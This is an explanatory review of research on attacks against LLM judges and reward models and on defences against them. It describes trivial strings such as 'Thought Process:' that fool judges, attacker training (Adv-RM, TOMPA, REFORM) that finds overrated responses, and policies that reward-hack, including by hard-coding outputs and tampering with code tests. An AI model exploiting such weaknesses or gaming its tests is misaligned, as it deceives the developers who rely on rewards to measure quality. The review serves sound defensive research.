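Judge models can fail on inputs that take almost no search to find. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a failed training run in which Qwen2.5-72B judged whether responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy matched the reference answers. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens during training. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered "Thought Process:" and nothing else 94% of the time, and the judge marked about 90% of its responses correct.

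The researchers then tested ten such strings on five sets of questions. Four of the strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were phrases that often begin a solution, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. None contains an answer, so every approval is a false positive. The table gives the average false-positive rate across all strings and question sets, and the highest rate for any one string on any one set.

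| Judge | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 160,000 judgements | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on these plus 20,000 truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row is Master-RM, the researchers' fix. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it incorrect. A typical example is the statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average." None of the ten test strings appeared in the training data. The fix worked, but most of the improvement over the original Qwen model came from ordinary training on judgements, as the row above shows. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining weakness.

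A judge that rejected everything would have a false-positive rate of zero, so tests also need to measure how often a judge accepts correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verifiers, cites a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Adding truncated answers to the fine-tuning data avoided this problem. Accuracy on a benchmark of such judgements fell from 95.0% to 94.5%, but rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version.

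Remedies that did not require retraining the judge gave mixed results. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, worked very well for mathematics, where the larger model's rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their own answer with the reference, ignoring the response. On open-ended questions, removing the question lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to decide whether the response agrees with the reference.

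### Searching for more strings

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) went beyond the small test of ten hand-picked strings by searching for others. The search had each judge model predict how a solution might begin, followed its most likely continuations for up to seven tokens, and kept the strings that turned a "no" into a "yes". These strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions in 22 of the 24 combinations of six judges and four question sets.

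These rates count a question as lost if any string in the pool works, and one pool had 936 strings. The median rate for a single string was 30.3%. The rates also come from replacing the whole response with a string. When Li and colleagues appended the strings to a wrong solution instead, the average rate was 27.5% for a small Llama judge and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. The strings also worked on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter model that rates responses from 1 to 5 rather than answering yes or no. They raised the share of rejected RewardBench responses that it rated 4 or higher from 37.7% to 80.9%.

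The published Master-RM judge had rejected the ten original strings almost every time. At least one of the new strings fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the question set, but none fooled it when appended to a wrong solution. Its near-zero failure rate on the original strings was therefore partly due to the small test, although it remained far more robust than the general-purpose judges.

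Variety in the training strings can matter more than their strength. Li and colleagues retrained Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, and tested it on strings found using other model families. Before retraining, at least one string fooled it on 30.4% of questions. Training on the ten strings that had worked on the most prompts raised that share to 98.2%, while training on ten strings that covered nine kinds of pattern lowered it to 4.0%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may not replicate, but the gap is very large.

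They also tested whether a retrained judge protects a policy. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge supervised a half-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. The original judge wrongly approved at least 200 of 8,000 outputs in 5 of 10 runs. The retrained judge did so in none, and the average number of wrong approvals fell from 655 to 42. Most of the outputs that fooled the original judge were empty, an exploit the policy found without seeing any of the attack strings.

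### Which string a policy finds first

A string that always fools a judge does no harm if the policy never writes it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore multiply how often the starting policy produces a string by how often the judge accepts it. They then multiply by the number of responses in each training step to get the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, which they call exposure.

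Their runs used 256 responses per step. A string that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy writes in only 0.1% of responses has an exposure of 256 × 0.001 × 0.9, or about 0.2. A string that the judge accepts 60% of the time and the policy writes in 2% of responses has an exposure of about 3.1, so the policy should learn the second string first despite its lower acceptance rate.

In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first string it exploited had the highest exposure, but in only 6 did that string also have the highest acceptance rate. The policy did not learn to exploit any string with an exposure below 1.92. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted string is often the only rewarded response in its group and so has a larger effect on the policy.

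Lyu and colleagues had to plant the strings in the policy's earlier training to observe exploitation. Their original policy produced such strings in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The collapsed run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* had no planted strings, so policies evidently differ in how often they write them. A tester can measure a policy's rate before training begins. Lyu and colleagues found that 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of the number generated in one training run, were enough to identify every string that could become the first exploit.

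## Training a model to find overrated responses and retraining on them

Editing attacks start from a response that already has a bad label, and most of them leave it scrambled. A tester can instead train a language model, the attacker, to write overrated responses from scratch. An attacker rewarded only for a high score from the target reward model is an ordinary policy, and many of its responses will be good. Its reward has to rise when the target is wrong, which is hard to arrange because people can't judge every response it writes during training.

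Bukharin and colleagues get around this by using a second reward model as a checker. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards the attacker for responses that the target scores highly and the checker scores very low. They then add these responses to the target's training data as examples of bad answers and retrain the target.

### Disagreement between reward models

Disagreement between reward models is a poor guide to quality on ordinary text. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores on RewardBench. For the chosen responses, the median variance between models ranged from 3.81 in Chat to 5.14 in Safety, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points. Constant offsets between models may account for some of this spread, but the models also differed in which response in a pair they scored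 higher.

Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same labels from a gold model, changing only the random seed, and measured the correlation between the size of their disagreement and the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses from a trained attacker. Part of this difference is expected, because the attacker's responses cover a much wider range of disagreement, which makes a correlation easier to see.

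They conclude that very large disagreement is a useful sign of bad text, while small disagreement is mostly noise. This also counts against a popular defence: *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains policies on the average score of several reward models minus a penalty for disagreement. Early in training, when the policy still writes ordinary responses, that penalty would mostly add noise.

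### The attack reward for one response

Adv-RM first rescales both reward models so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's reward for a response is then

- target − k × checker, if the target score is above T
- target − 25, otherwise.

The threshold T is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The penalty weight k (λ in the paper) was tuned to 8, 10 or 12. Bukharin and colleagues posted the paper on 8 April 2025 and revised it three days later. The revised version gives the constant as −25 but also subtracts it, which would reward the attacker for missing the threshold. The minus sign is presumably a mistake.

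Suppose that T is 0.2 and k is 10, and that the attacker writes some fluent nonsense. The target scores it 0.8, which is above the threshold, and the checker scores it −2.5. The attack reward is

0.8 − 10 × (−2.5) = 25.8.

Other responses to the same prompt would earn much less:

| Response | Target | Checker | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent nonsense that only the target scores well | 0.8 | −2.5 | 25.8 |
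| Good answer that the target scores far too generously | 4.0 | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| Good answer that both score about the same | 1.0 | 0.9 | −8.0 |
| Bad answer that both score low | −1.5 | −2.0 | −26.5 |

The large weight on the checker stops the attacker from favoring the generously scored good answer. With k = 1, that answer would get a reward of 3.4 and the nonsense only 3.3, even though the nonsense is the real failure. Without the threshold, the bad answer in the last row would get 18.5, and the attacker could get a high reward for terrible writing that the target already scores correctly.

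### Turning attacks into training pairs

The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learns through RLOO, writing four responses to each prompt. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the responses that the attacker writes throughout its training, not just at the end.
2. Keep a response only if its target score is above T and its value of target − k × checker is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
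3. Pair it with an ordinary response to the same prompt that has an above-average target score, but a lower one than the attack. Label the ordinary response chosen and the attack rejected.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new model, add what the attacker finds, and train from scratch again.

If target − k × checker has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 9 for ordinary responses, the cut-off in step 2 is 15.6. The nonsense response above scores 25.8, so it passes. A response with a target score of 0.5 and a checker score of −1.2 would score 12.5 and be dropped.

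No one reads the pairs before training. The labels rest on the assumption that a response this far from normal is worse than an ordinary one, which is reasonable only if the attack nearly always works. On a normal curve, 2.5% of ordinary responses would also exceed the cut-off. With a weak attacker, these ordinary responses could make up much of the data, and the new reward model would learn to penalise some good answers.

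In the synthetic experiments, Adv-RM found a response that met the strict criterion for all 128 test prompts. The target and checker were 8-billion-parameter models trained on labels from the Nemotron 70B gold model, and they differed only in the order of their training data. Bukharin and colleagues also trained an ordinary policy for 150 steps, three times as long as it took to reach its best results, and it met the strict criterion on only 1.3% of prompts. Its responses were often still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. The attack's 100% success rate therefore did not mean that ordinary training would soon run into the same failures.

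### Attack rates on three large reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three published reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. They used Nemotron 70B as the checker for Skywork and Nemotron 340B, and an unpublished NVIDIA model as the checker for Nemotron 70B. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the target preferred the worse response in a pair. The human figures come from about 50 pairs per method, and the others from 128 prompts.

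| Target | Method | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Synonym swaps (TextFooler) | 19.6% | 56% | 2% |
| | Ordinary policy, overtrained | 20.0% | 32% | 14% |
| | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Synonym swaps (TextFooler) | 13.2% | 27% | 1% |
| | Ordinary policy, overtrained | 23.6% | 7% | 3% |
| | Adv-RM | 83.0% | 71% | 24% |
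| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Synonym swaps (TextFooler) | 17.9% | 38% | 2% |
| | Ordinary policy, overtrained | 17.7% | 23% | 19% |
| | Adv-RM | 78.9% | 76% | 82% |

Each target had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt. Nemotron 70B rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. A response that repeats the prompt is useless, but one without punctuation may still contain the right answer. The loose criterion, which the researchers used with these judges, counts each as one success, so the 79% for Nemotron 340B and the 100% for Skywork don't measure how much damage each weakness would do in training.

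### Why people and Llama 405B disagreed

For Nemotron 70B, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed 24%. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so chance can't explain it.

Some of it probably comes from the voting rule. An attack counted only if Llama picked the ordinary response in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first response would confirm no attacks, even if every one had worked. The results for synonym swaps fit this explanation. Llama confirmed only 1% or 2% of them on each target, well below both the human raters and DeepSeek-R1, so it seems to have trouble judging similar responses consistently.

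But the same rule applied to the other two targets, where Llama confirmed 99% and 82% of the Adv-RM attacks, so something about the attacks on Nemotron 70B must have made them harder for Llama to judge. They contain gibberish inside long text that otherwise looks normal, and Llama may have given the whole response credit for the readable parts. Nemotron 70B is also built on a Llama 3.1 model, so the judge and the target may share the weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same mistakes when they have the same developer or base architecture. Results for the overtrained policy offer some further support. Against Nemotron 70B, people preferred the ordinary response in 24% of the policy's pairs, but DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 7% and Llama in 3%.

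The published rates combine cases where Llama preferred the attack with cases where its preference changed when the responses were swapped, so they don't show how much each contributes. A tester can easily record the two separately. If most of the missing confirmations are reversals, the judge is inconsistent and a better prompt may help. If Llama preferred the gibberish in both orders, the tester needs a different judge.

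### What the attack depends on

Bukharin and colleagues tested Adv-RM with parts removed in the synthetic setting. The full method succeeded 92.9% of the time on the training prompts under the strict criterion. The rate fell to 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% without the extra weight on the checker and zero without the threshold. It is unclear whether they removed each part on its own or in addition to the earlier ones. If the removals were cumulative, removing the threshold accounts for only the last 16.4 points of the drop.

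The attacks transferred poorly between targets, probably because each target had its own weakness. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared ten reward models and found that they differed starkly in which single tokens they scored highest, even among models from the same developer.

Even when an attack is optimised separately for each reward model, its results can vary widely. *Reward Under Attack* searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed mathematical solutions. On new problems, the average score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter version's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and that of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell. Each test used only eight solutions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two Skywork models is large. Testers can't assume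 that attacks developed for one reward model will test another fairly, so they have to train a new attacker for each target.

### Policies trained against the repaired reward model

Bukharin and colleagues attacked the three large reward models but did not retrain them. They tested retraining on reward models with 8 billion parameters, which they used to train policies of the same size.

With real preference data, the policy trained against an ordinary reward model did best after about 80 steps. The policy trained against a reward model retrained with Adv-RM stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. In the synthetic experiments, where the gold reward was available, retraining mostly prevented the later decline but raised the peak only slightly.

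The benefit therefore depends on whether the developer can tell when to stop training. A developer who can measure true quality every few steps could stop an ordinary run at its peak and lose very little. Most developers can't, because frequent human evaluation is expensive. For them, a reward model that stays accurate for longer is safer.

Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the Nemotron 70B reward model judged the policies on 128 held-out prompts, without human raters. Llama had missed most of the human-confirmed gibberish, and Nemotron 70B had rewarded it. The judges could have overlooked some reward hacking, although the improvement in stability appeared with all three.

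The researchers also compared Adv-RM with defences that need less compute. Two of these average the scores of several reward models, and one of the two also subtracts a penalty when the models disagree. Another, called RRM, requires no attacker and adds training pairs that contrast a response to the prompt with a random response to a different prompt. RRM did well, but training with Adv-RM was much more stable. The two methods can be combined.

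Policy performance peaked with around 1,000 added adversarial pairs and got worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too alike, so adding many of them makes the reward model overfit to a few tricks. After two rounds their attack no longer succeeded, and further rounds improved the policy little. That result applies to this attacker, checker and search budget, and a stronger attack might still succeed. Tamber and colleagues' larger search broke a retriever that had looked almost safe under a smaller one.

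The cost is about three times that of normal training. Training an ordinary reward model takes 32 GPU-hours on A100 processors and training a policy takes 192, for a total of 224. Each round of Adv-RM adds another 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model:

224 + 2 × (192 + 32) = 672.

This sum leaves out the checker. Training one of the same size would add at least another 32 hours.

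With the change, the average RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, a gain not much larger than the benchmark's sampling error. Chat Hard improved from 61.2 to 64.0, or about 13 more correct pairs, while Chat fell from 97.2 to 96.1. The researchers had picked checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, which makes the small gain even harder to interpret. A developer could not have predicted from these two averages that one reward model would last two to three times as long as the other in training.

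### TOMPA: searching outside readable language

Adv-RM's attacker is a language model that writes its responses directly, so its text tends to be close to ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues removed this limit with the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), which also needs no checker.

A language model handles text as a list of token numbers, and each model family has its own numbering. TOMPA replaces every token in the attacker's response before passing it to the target, using a rule that stays fixed throughout training. In one version, the attacker is a Qwen model and TOMPA looks up its token numbers in the Llama vocabulary, so token 5,000 becomes whatever text fragment has that number in Llama's list. The other version uses a Llama attacker and shuffles the Llama vocabulary once at random.

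Either way, a fluent response turns into nonsense. The target scores the nonsense as an answer to the original prompt, and GRPO uses that score to make the attacker's original tokens more or less likely. No KL penalty keeps the attacker near its starting point. The attacker trained on 10,000 WildChat prompts and could write up to 2,048 tokens per response.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, which includes factual questions, creative writing and requests for opinions. They attacked two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama version that leads RewardBench 2. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the share of responses that beat GPT-5's answer.

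| Response | Llama-based target | Qwen-based target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1.0%) |
| TOMPA, token numbers from another model | 33.6 (97.6%) | 16.9 (97.9%) |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

The random-token scores confirm that the targets do not reward nonsense in general, and shuffling the vocabulary does not by itself produce high scores either. Before training, the shuffled responses averaged −18.2 on the Llama-based target, lower than random tokens, and only 9 of 800 outscored GPT-5. The high scores came from reinforcement learning, which found the rare patterns that this reward model overrates.

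One winning response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog mixed programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" with fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. In the version that borrows another model's token numbers, the published example also repeats the name of a reserved control token many times. A developer could strip such names before scoring, but the story example suggests that this would not stop the attack.

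Scores depended heavily on length. Zhang and colleagues took the responses from the version with borrowed token numbers, cut them at intervals of 256 tokens, and scored each piece on the Llama-based target. Short pieces scored below zero, and pieces of up to 1,792 tokens stayed below GPT-5's average. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the average score jumped from about 7 to over 30. A tester who limited responses to 1,000 tokens would have missed this failure. A strict length limit might also block these responses in training, but an attacker trained under that limit could find shorter ones.

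Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training on TOMPA's examples as future work, so it is unknown whether training on about 1,000 pairs of nonsense and ordinary answers would fix the problem or whether the attacker would find a different kind of nonsense.

### Would an ordinary policy write such text?

A reasonable objection is that TOMPA's responses are irrelevant to normal training, because a policy that starts from fluent language and is trained with a KL penalty for moving away from it should never reach them. However, the penalty alone gives less protection than one might expect.

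The ideal KL-penalised policy multiplies starting probabilities by exp(reward / λ), so the protection from the KL penalty depends on the range of the scores. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image models, shows that when rewards are either 0 or 1, no output can become more than exp(1/λ) times as likely as it was at the start. If λ = 0.01, that limit is exp(100).

Skywork's scores cover a much wider range. The shuffled nonsense scored an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers, so with the same λ it could gain a factor of exp(2,630) over answers as good as GPT-5's. Spread over 2,048 tokens, this would compensate for text that is about 1.3 nats per token less likely than those answers. Text that looks random is far less likely than that, since a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 has a log-probability of about −11.8 nats. But repetitive text is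 more likely, because a language model soon predicts that a repeated phrase will continue, and much of TOMPA's output is repetitive. A penalty of this size would therefore rule out most nonsense, but not necessarily all of it. Squeezing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 without changing λ would reduce the 1.3 nats per token to only 0.05, but would also weaken the reward for good answers.

The way policies learn is a stronger reason to doubt that they would reach these responses. A response with a starting probability of exp(−2,630) will never come up by chance, so a policy would have to reach it in small steps, each rewarded more than the last. The length test suggests that such a route may not exist, since unfinished versions of these responses score worse than a good answer.

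Theory also partly supports the objection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a KL penalty works well if errors in the reward become rare quickly enough as they get larger. Otherwise, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward and be no better than the starting model. In the reward models they tested, large errors appeared to be rare enough. TOMPA doesn't contradict this result, because it shows that huge errors exist, not that the starting policy has any realistic chance of producing responses that trigger them.

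The objection is much weaker as a defence of the reward model, because a policy can exploit the model without writing nonsense. *Reward Under Attack* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on competition mathematics, using only process reward model scores and no attacker. With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. By then the policy's entire answer was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence is ordinary language, and it contains none of the wrong steps that the Qwen model is trained to detect.

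The researchers then paraphrased the answers that the Skywork model had rewarded, keeping the mathematics the same. On new problems, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so 43% of the gain from training came from wording alone. The rest remained after paraphrasing, but the policy's accuracy was too low for correct solutions to explain most of it. The problems were very hard for such a small policy, so it could gain little by trying to solve them.

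Adv-RM also shows that a model can go from ordinary language to partial gibberish without a token mapping. Its attacker started as a normal chat model but learned to put gibberish in the middle of long responses because Nemotron 70B rewarded them. The attacker was also rewarded for low checker scores, so an ordinary policy might not learn to do this. Still, it is much more plausible that a policy would end up writing mostly readable text than 2,048 tokens of nonsense. No KL penalty applies to text that outsiders submit for a reward model to score, for example when a developer uses the reward model to filter training data.

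### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM finds a failure only when the checker gets the response right. Suppose that the target and the checker both overrate a confident but false answer, with scores of 2.0 and 1.8. With k = 10, the attack reward is

2.0 − 10 × 1.8 = −16.0,

which is lower than the −8.0 for the ordinary good answer in the earlier example. The attacker doesn't just overlook shared errors, it learns to avoid them. After two rounds, a developer could have a reward model that passes every attack and still overrates this kind of answer as much as before.

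No cleverer use of the two scores can solve this. Write each model's score as the true quality q, plus an error c that both models share, plus an error of its own:

- target = q + c + u₁
- checker = q + c + u₂

Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared error and leaves u₁ − u₂. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved a more general version for any number of judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Adding any amount to q and subtracting the same amount from c doesn't change any score. Without outside evidence or further assumptions, a tester therefore can't use the scores to distinguish an excellent response from one that every model overrates.

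Real reward models do share many errors. If the average correlation between the errors of J models is ρ, then averaging their scores removes as much error as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. They measured the errors against yet another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all four share, so the true figure may be higher.

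A checker is more useful if it was pretrained separately from the reward model it checks. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the same language model from different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one of them was used to pick the best of n responses, reward models from the same pretraining run gave its choice higher scores than those from other runs did. Models from different runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Their disagreement also grew during policy training, when a checker is most needed.

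By that standard, the checker in Adv-RM's synthetic experiments was poor, because it shared its base model and data with the target. It still exposed failures on every test prompt, so even a small difference between two models can be enough to reveal many failures. The most successful attack on a large model also had the clearest difference between target and checker, with a Skywork target built on Gemma and an NVIDIA checker built on Llama, but three targets are too few to show that this difference explains the attack's success.

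Separately pretrained reward models still shared errors in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Policies trained against groups of these models wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality. Assistants overused stock answer formats. All the reward models in a group had learned the same mistaken preference, probably from the data they shared. Using the lowest score in the group doesn't help then, because this works only if at least one member does not overrate the response. More accurate checkers may also help less than hoped, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

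TOMPA avoids this blind spot because it has no checker, but this works only because the text it produces is so bad that nobody needs to judge it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang) also has no checker and uses the target itself to guide the search. Finding fluent responses that both models overrate requires other evidence, such as a program that checks the answer or a person who reads it. A tester could train a policy to raise both scores and then have people read 50 of its highest-scoring responses. If one in ten of the policy's highest-scoring responses were overrated, and the readers could recognise them, the chance of finding at least one would be over 99%.

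## Other ways to repair a reward model that has been fooled

Developers who lack the resources for Adv-RM can look for bad training pairs without training an attacker, reuse the preference data they already have, or change the training loss. They can also leave the reward model unchanged and filter its rewards. A similar attack-and-repair loop also works on written grading criteria, with no reward model to retrain.

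### REFORM: steering text towards the reward model's mistakes

Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model's own scores to write responses that it gets wrong. To find bad responses with high scores, their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained on preference pairs with the labels swapped, so that it writes the kind of answer people rejected. It then builds a response one token at a time:

1. The policy proposes its five most likely next tokens.
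2. The reward model scores the unfinished response with each of these tokens added.
3. REFORM keeps the token with the highest sum of score and α × log-probability, where α sets the weight on fluency.

To find good responses with low scores, the method uses a normally trained policy and picks low-scoring tokens instead. Generating a 200-token response requires 1,000 reward-model scores. These scores are rough because the reward model was trained on finished responses.

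Pathmanathan and Huang apply this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work found to be especially influential in training. A new bad response counts as a failure if it outscores the chosen response, and a new good response counts as one if it scores below the rejected response. They add the failures to the original data with the intended labels and train a new reward model from scratch. In one example, where a user asks how to steal personal data, the chosen response scores 3.4, while REFORM's response, a misspelt set of instructions, scores 6.0.

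They tested REFORM on two preference datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless (HH) data and PKU BeaverTails, which focuses on safety. REFORM increased the size of each dataset by only 10%. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, but each test set had only 512 pairs, so these drops could be due to chance.

The robustness test used a Llama model to make responses wordier, or to repeat, capitalise or misspell the harmful words in them. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less after REFORM than after ordinary training, though capitalisation was a partial exception. However, REFORM's own examples include misspelt, oddly capitalised and long-winded text, so the test resembled what the new model had trained on.

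Some of the new labels are also questionable. When a user asks for a shampoo prank, REFORM writes a garbled refusal containing "bad rabbbiath" and treats it as a good response with an unfairly low score. Training on such pairs could teach the reward model to tolerate gibberish. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that a policy stays close to its fluent starting point, so it won't learn to write this way. In their runs with best-of-16 sampling, PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), the text stayed readable, and Gemini rated it as harmless as before or slightly more so.

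Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone might save compute, but on BeaverTails it cut accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's internal state raised accuracy only to 52.3%. Mixing the original pairs into the fine-tuning might work better, but the experiments did not include this.

### RRM: borrowing responses from other prompts

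Both responses in an ordinary preference pair address the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the right one without using the prompt. If the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, a model that always picks the longer one is right 80% of the time. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) makes this shortcut less useful by adding training pairs that include responses written for other prompts.

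Robust reward model training (RRM) shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two responses and four borrowed from other prompts. This gives 14 new comparisons per prompt. Eight pair one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response always wins. The other six compare two borrowed responses and count as ties. In the first eight, winners and losers come from the same pool of responses, so length and formatting don't predict which one wins.

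The original 700,000 pairs would have produced almost 10 million additional examples. Liu and colleagues ran their ordinary reward model on a random half of these and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left about a third of the examples they tested, which brought the training set to 2.4 million examples.

RRM raised the RewardBench average of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 80.6 to 84.2. The Chat Hard score rose from 51.5 to 65.6, but the Reasoning score fell from 94.6 to 90.6. The effects on policies were larger. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language-model judge compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

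| Policy | Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | RRM | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model | Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model | RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

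Selecting from 64 samples instead of 8 raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points with RRM but by less than 4 with the ordinary model. The ties contributed little, since the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate was still 51.7% without them.

The researchers argue that training on the added comparisons removes the influence of features such as length. The data don't guarantee this, because a reward model could fit every comparison by checking whether each response is on topic and then preferring the longer of two relevant ones. The much shorter answers suggest that RRM mostly avoided this. RRM is less likely to help with errors that depend on the prompt, such as agreeing with a user's false claim, because borrowed responses rarely contain them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead uses language models to write training examples that change particular attributes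 of an answer.

Liu and colleagues also planted a weakness by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. When they added the phrase at random to new responses, best-of-n sampling picked responses with the phrase less often using RRM than using the ordinary model. RRM was not designed around this phrase, but they also did not adapt the phrase to the repair.

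REFORM adds far less data than RRM. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, RRM made each dataset eight times as large, and the resulting reward models were less robust on average to the four test changes.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing: filtering the reward

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a classifier, the Auditor, to recognise when a policy is exploiting it. The Auditor has 25 to 50 million parameters. It takes as input the internal state that the reward model's last layer turns into a score, and estimates the probability A that the response is genuinely good. A second model, the Hacker, learns through PPO to get high scores while keeping A high. The two models train in alternation.

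This method does not avoid training an adversarial policy, but it does avoid retraining the reward model. It also needs no human labels for the Hacker's responses. The Auditor learns what good responses look like from the chosen responses in the preference data. To pick out likely exploits, Beigi and colleagues calculate

suspicion = (1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the chosen one, divided by the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. C compares two directions in the reward model's internal state: from the rejected response to the Hacker's response, and from the rejected response to the chosen one. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. If the rejected, chosen and Hacker responses score 1.0, 2.0 and 3.5, G is 1.5. The suspicion is then 1.2 if C is 0.2, but only 0.15 if C is 0.9, because the Hacker's response then looks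 like a better version of the chosen one.

After this stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on

gated reward = reward × A^γ.

With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with A = 0.25 keeps 6%. This works only if rewards are positive. Multiplying a score of −4 by 0.06 raises it to −0.24, which would reward the exploit. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry model's scores is arbitrary, so a developer using one would first have to shift or rescale the scores.

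The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Code gaming is the share of solutions that GPT-4 judged to hard-code the expected outputs or tamper with the tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming | Held-out code tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
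| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
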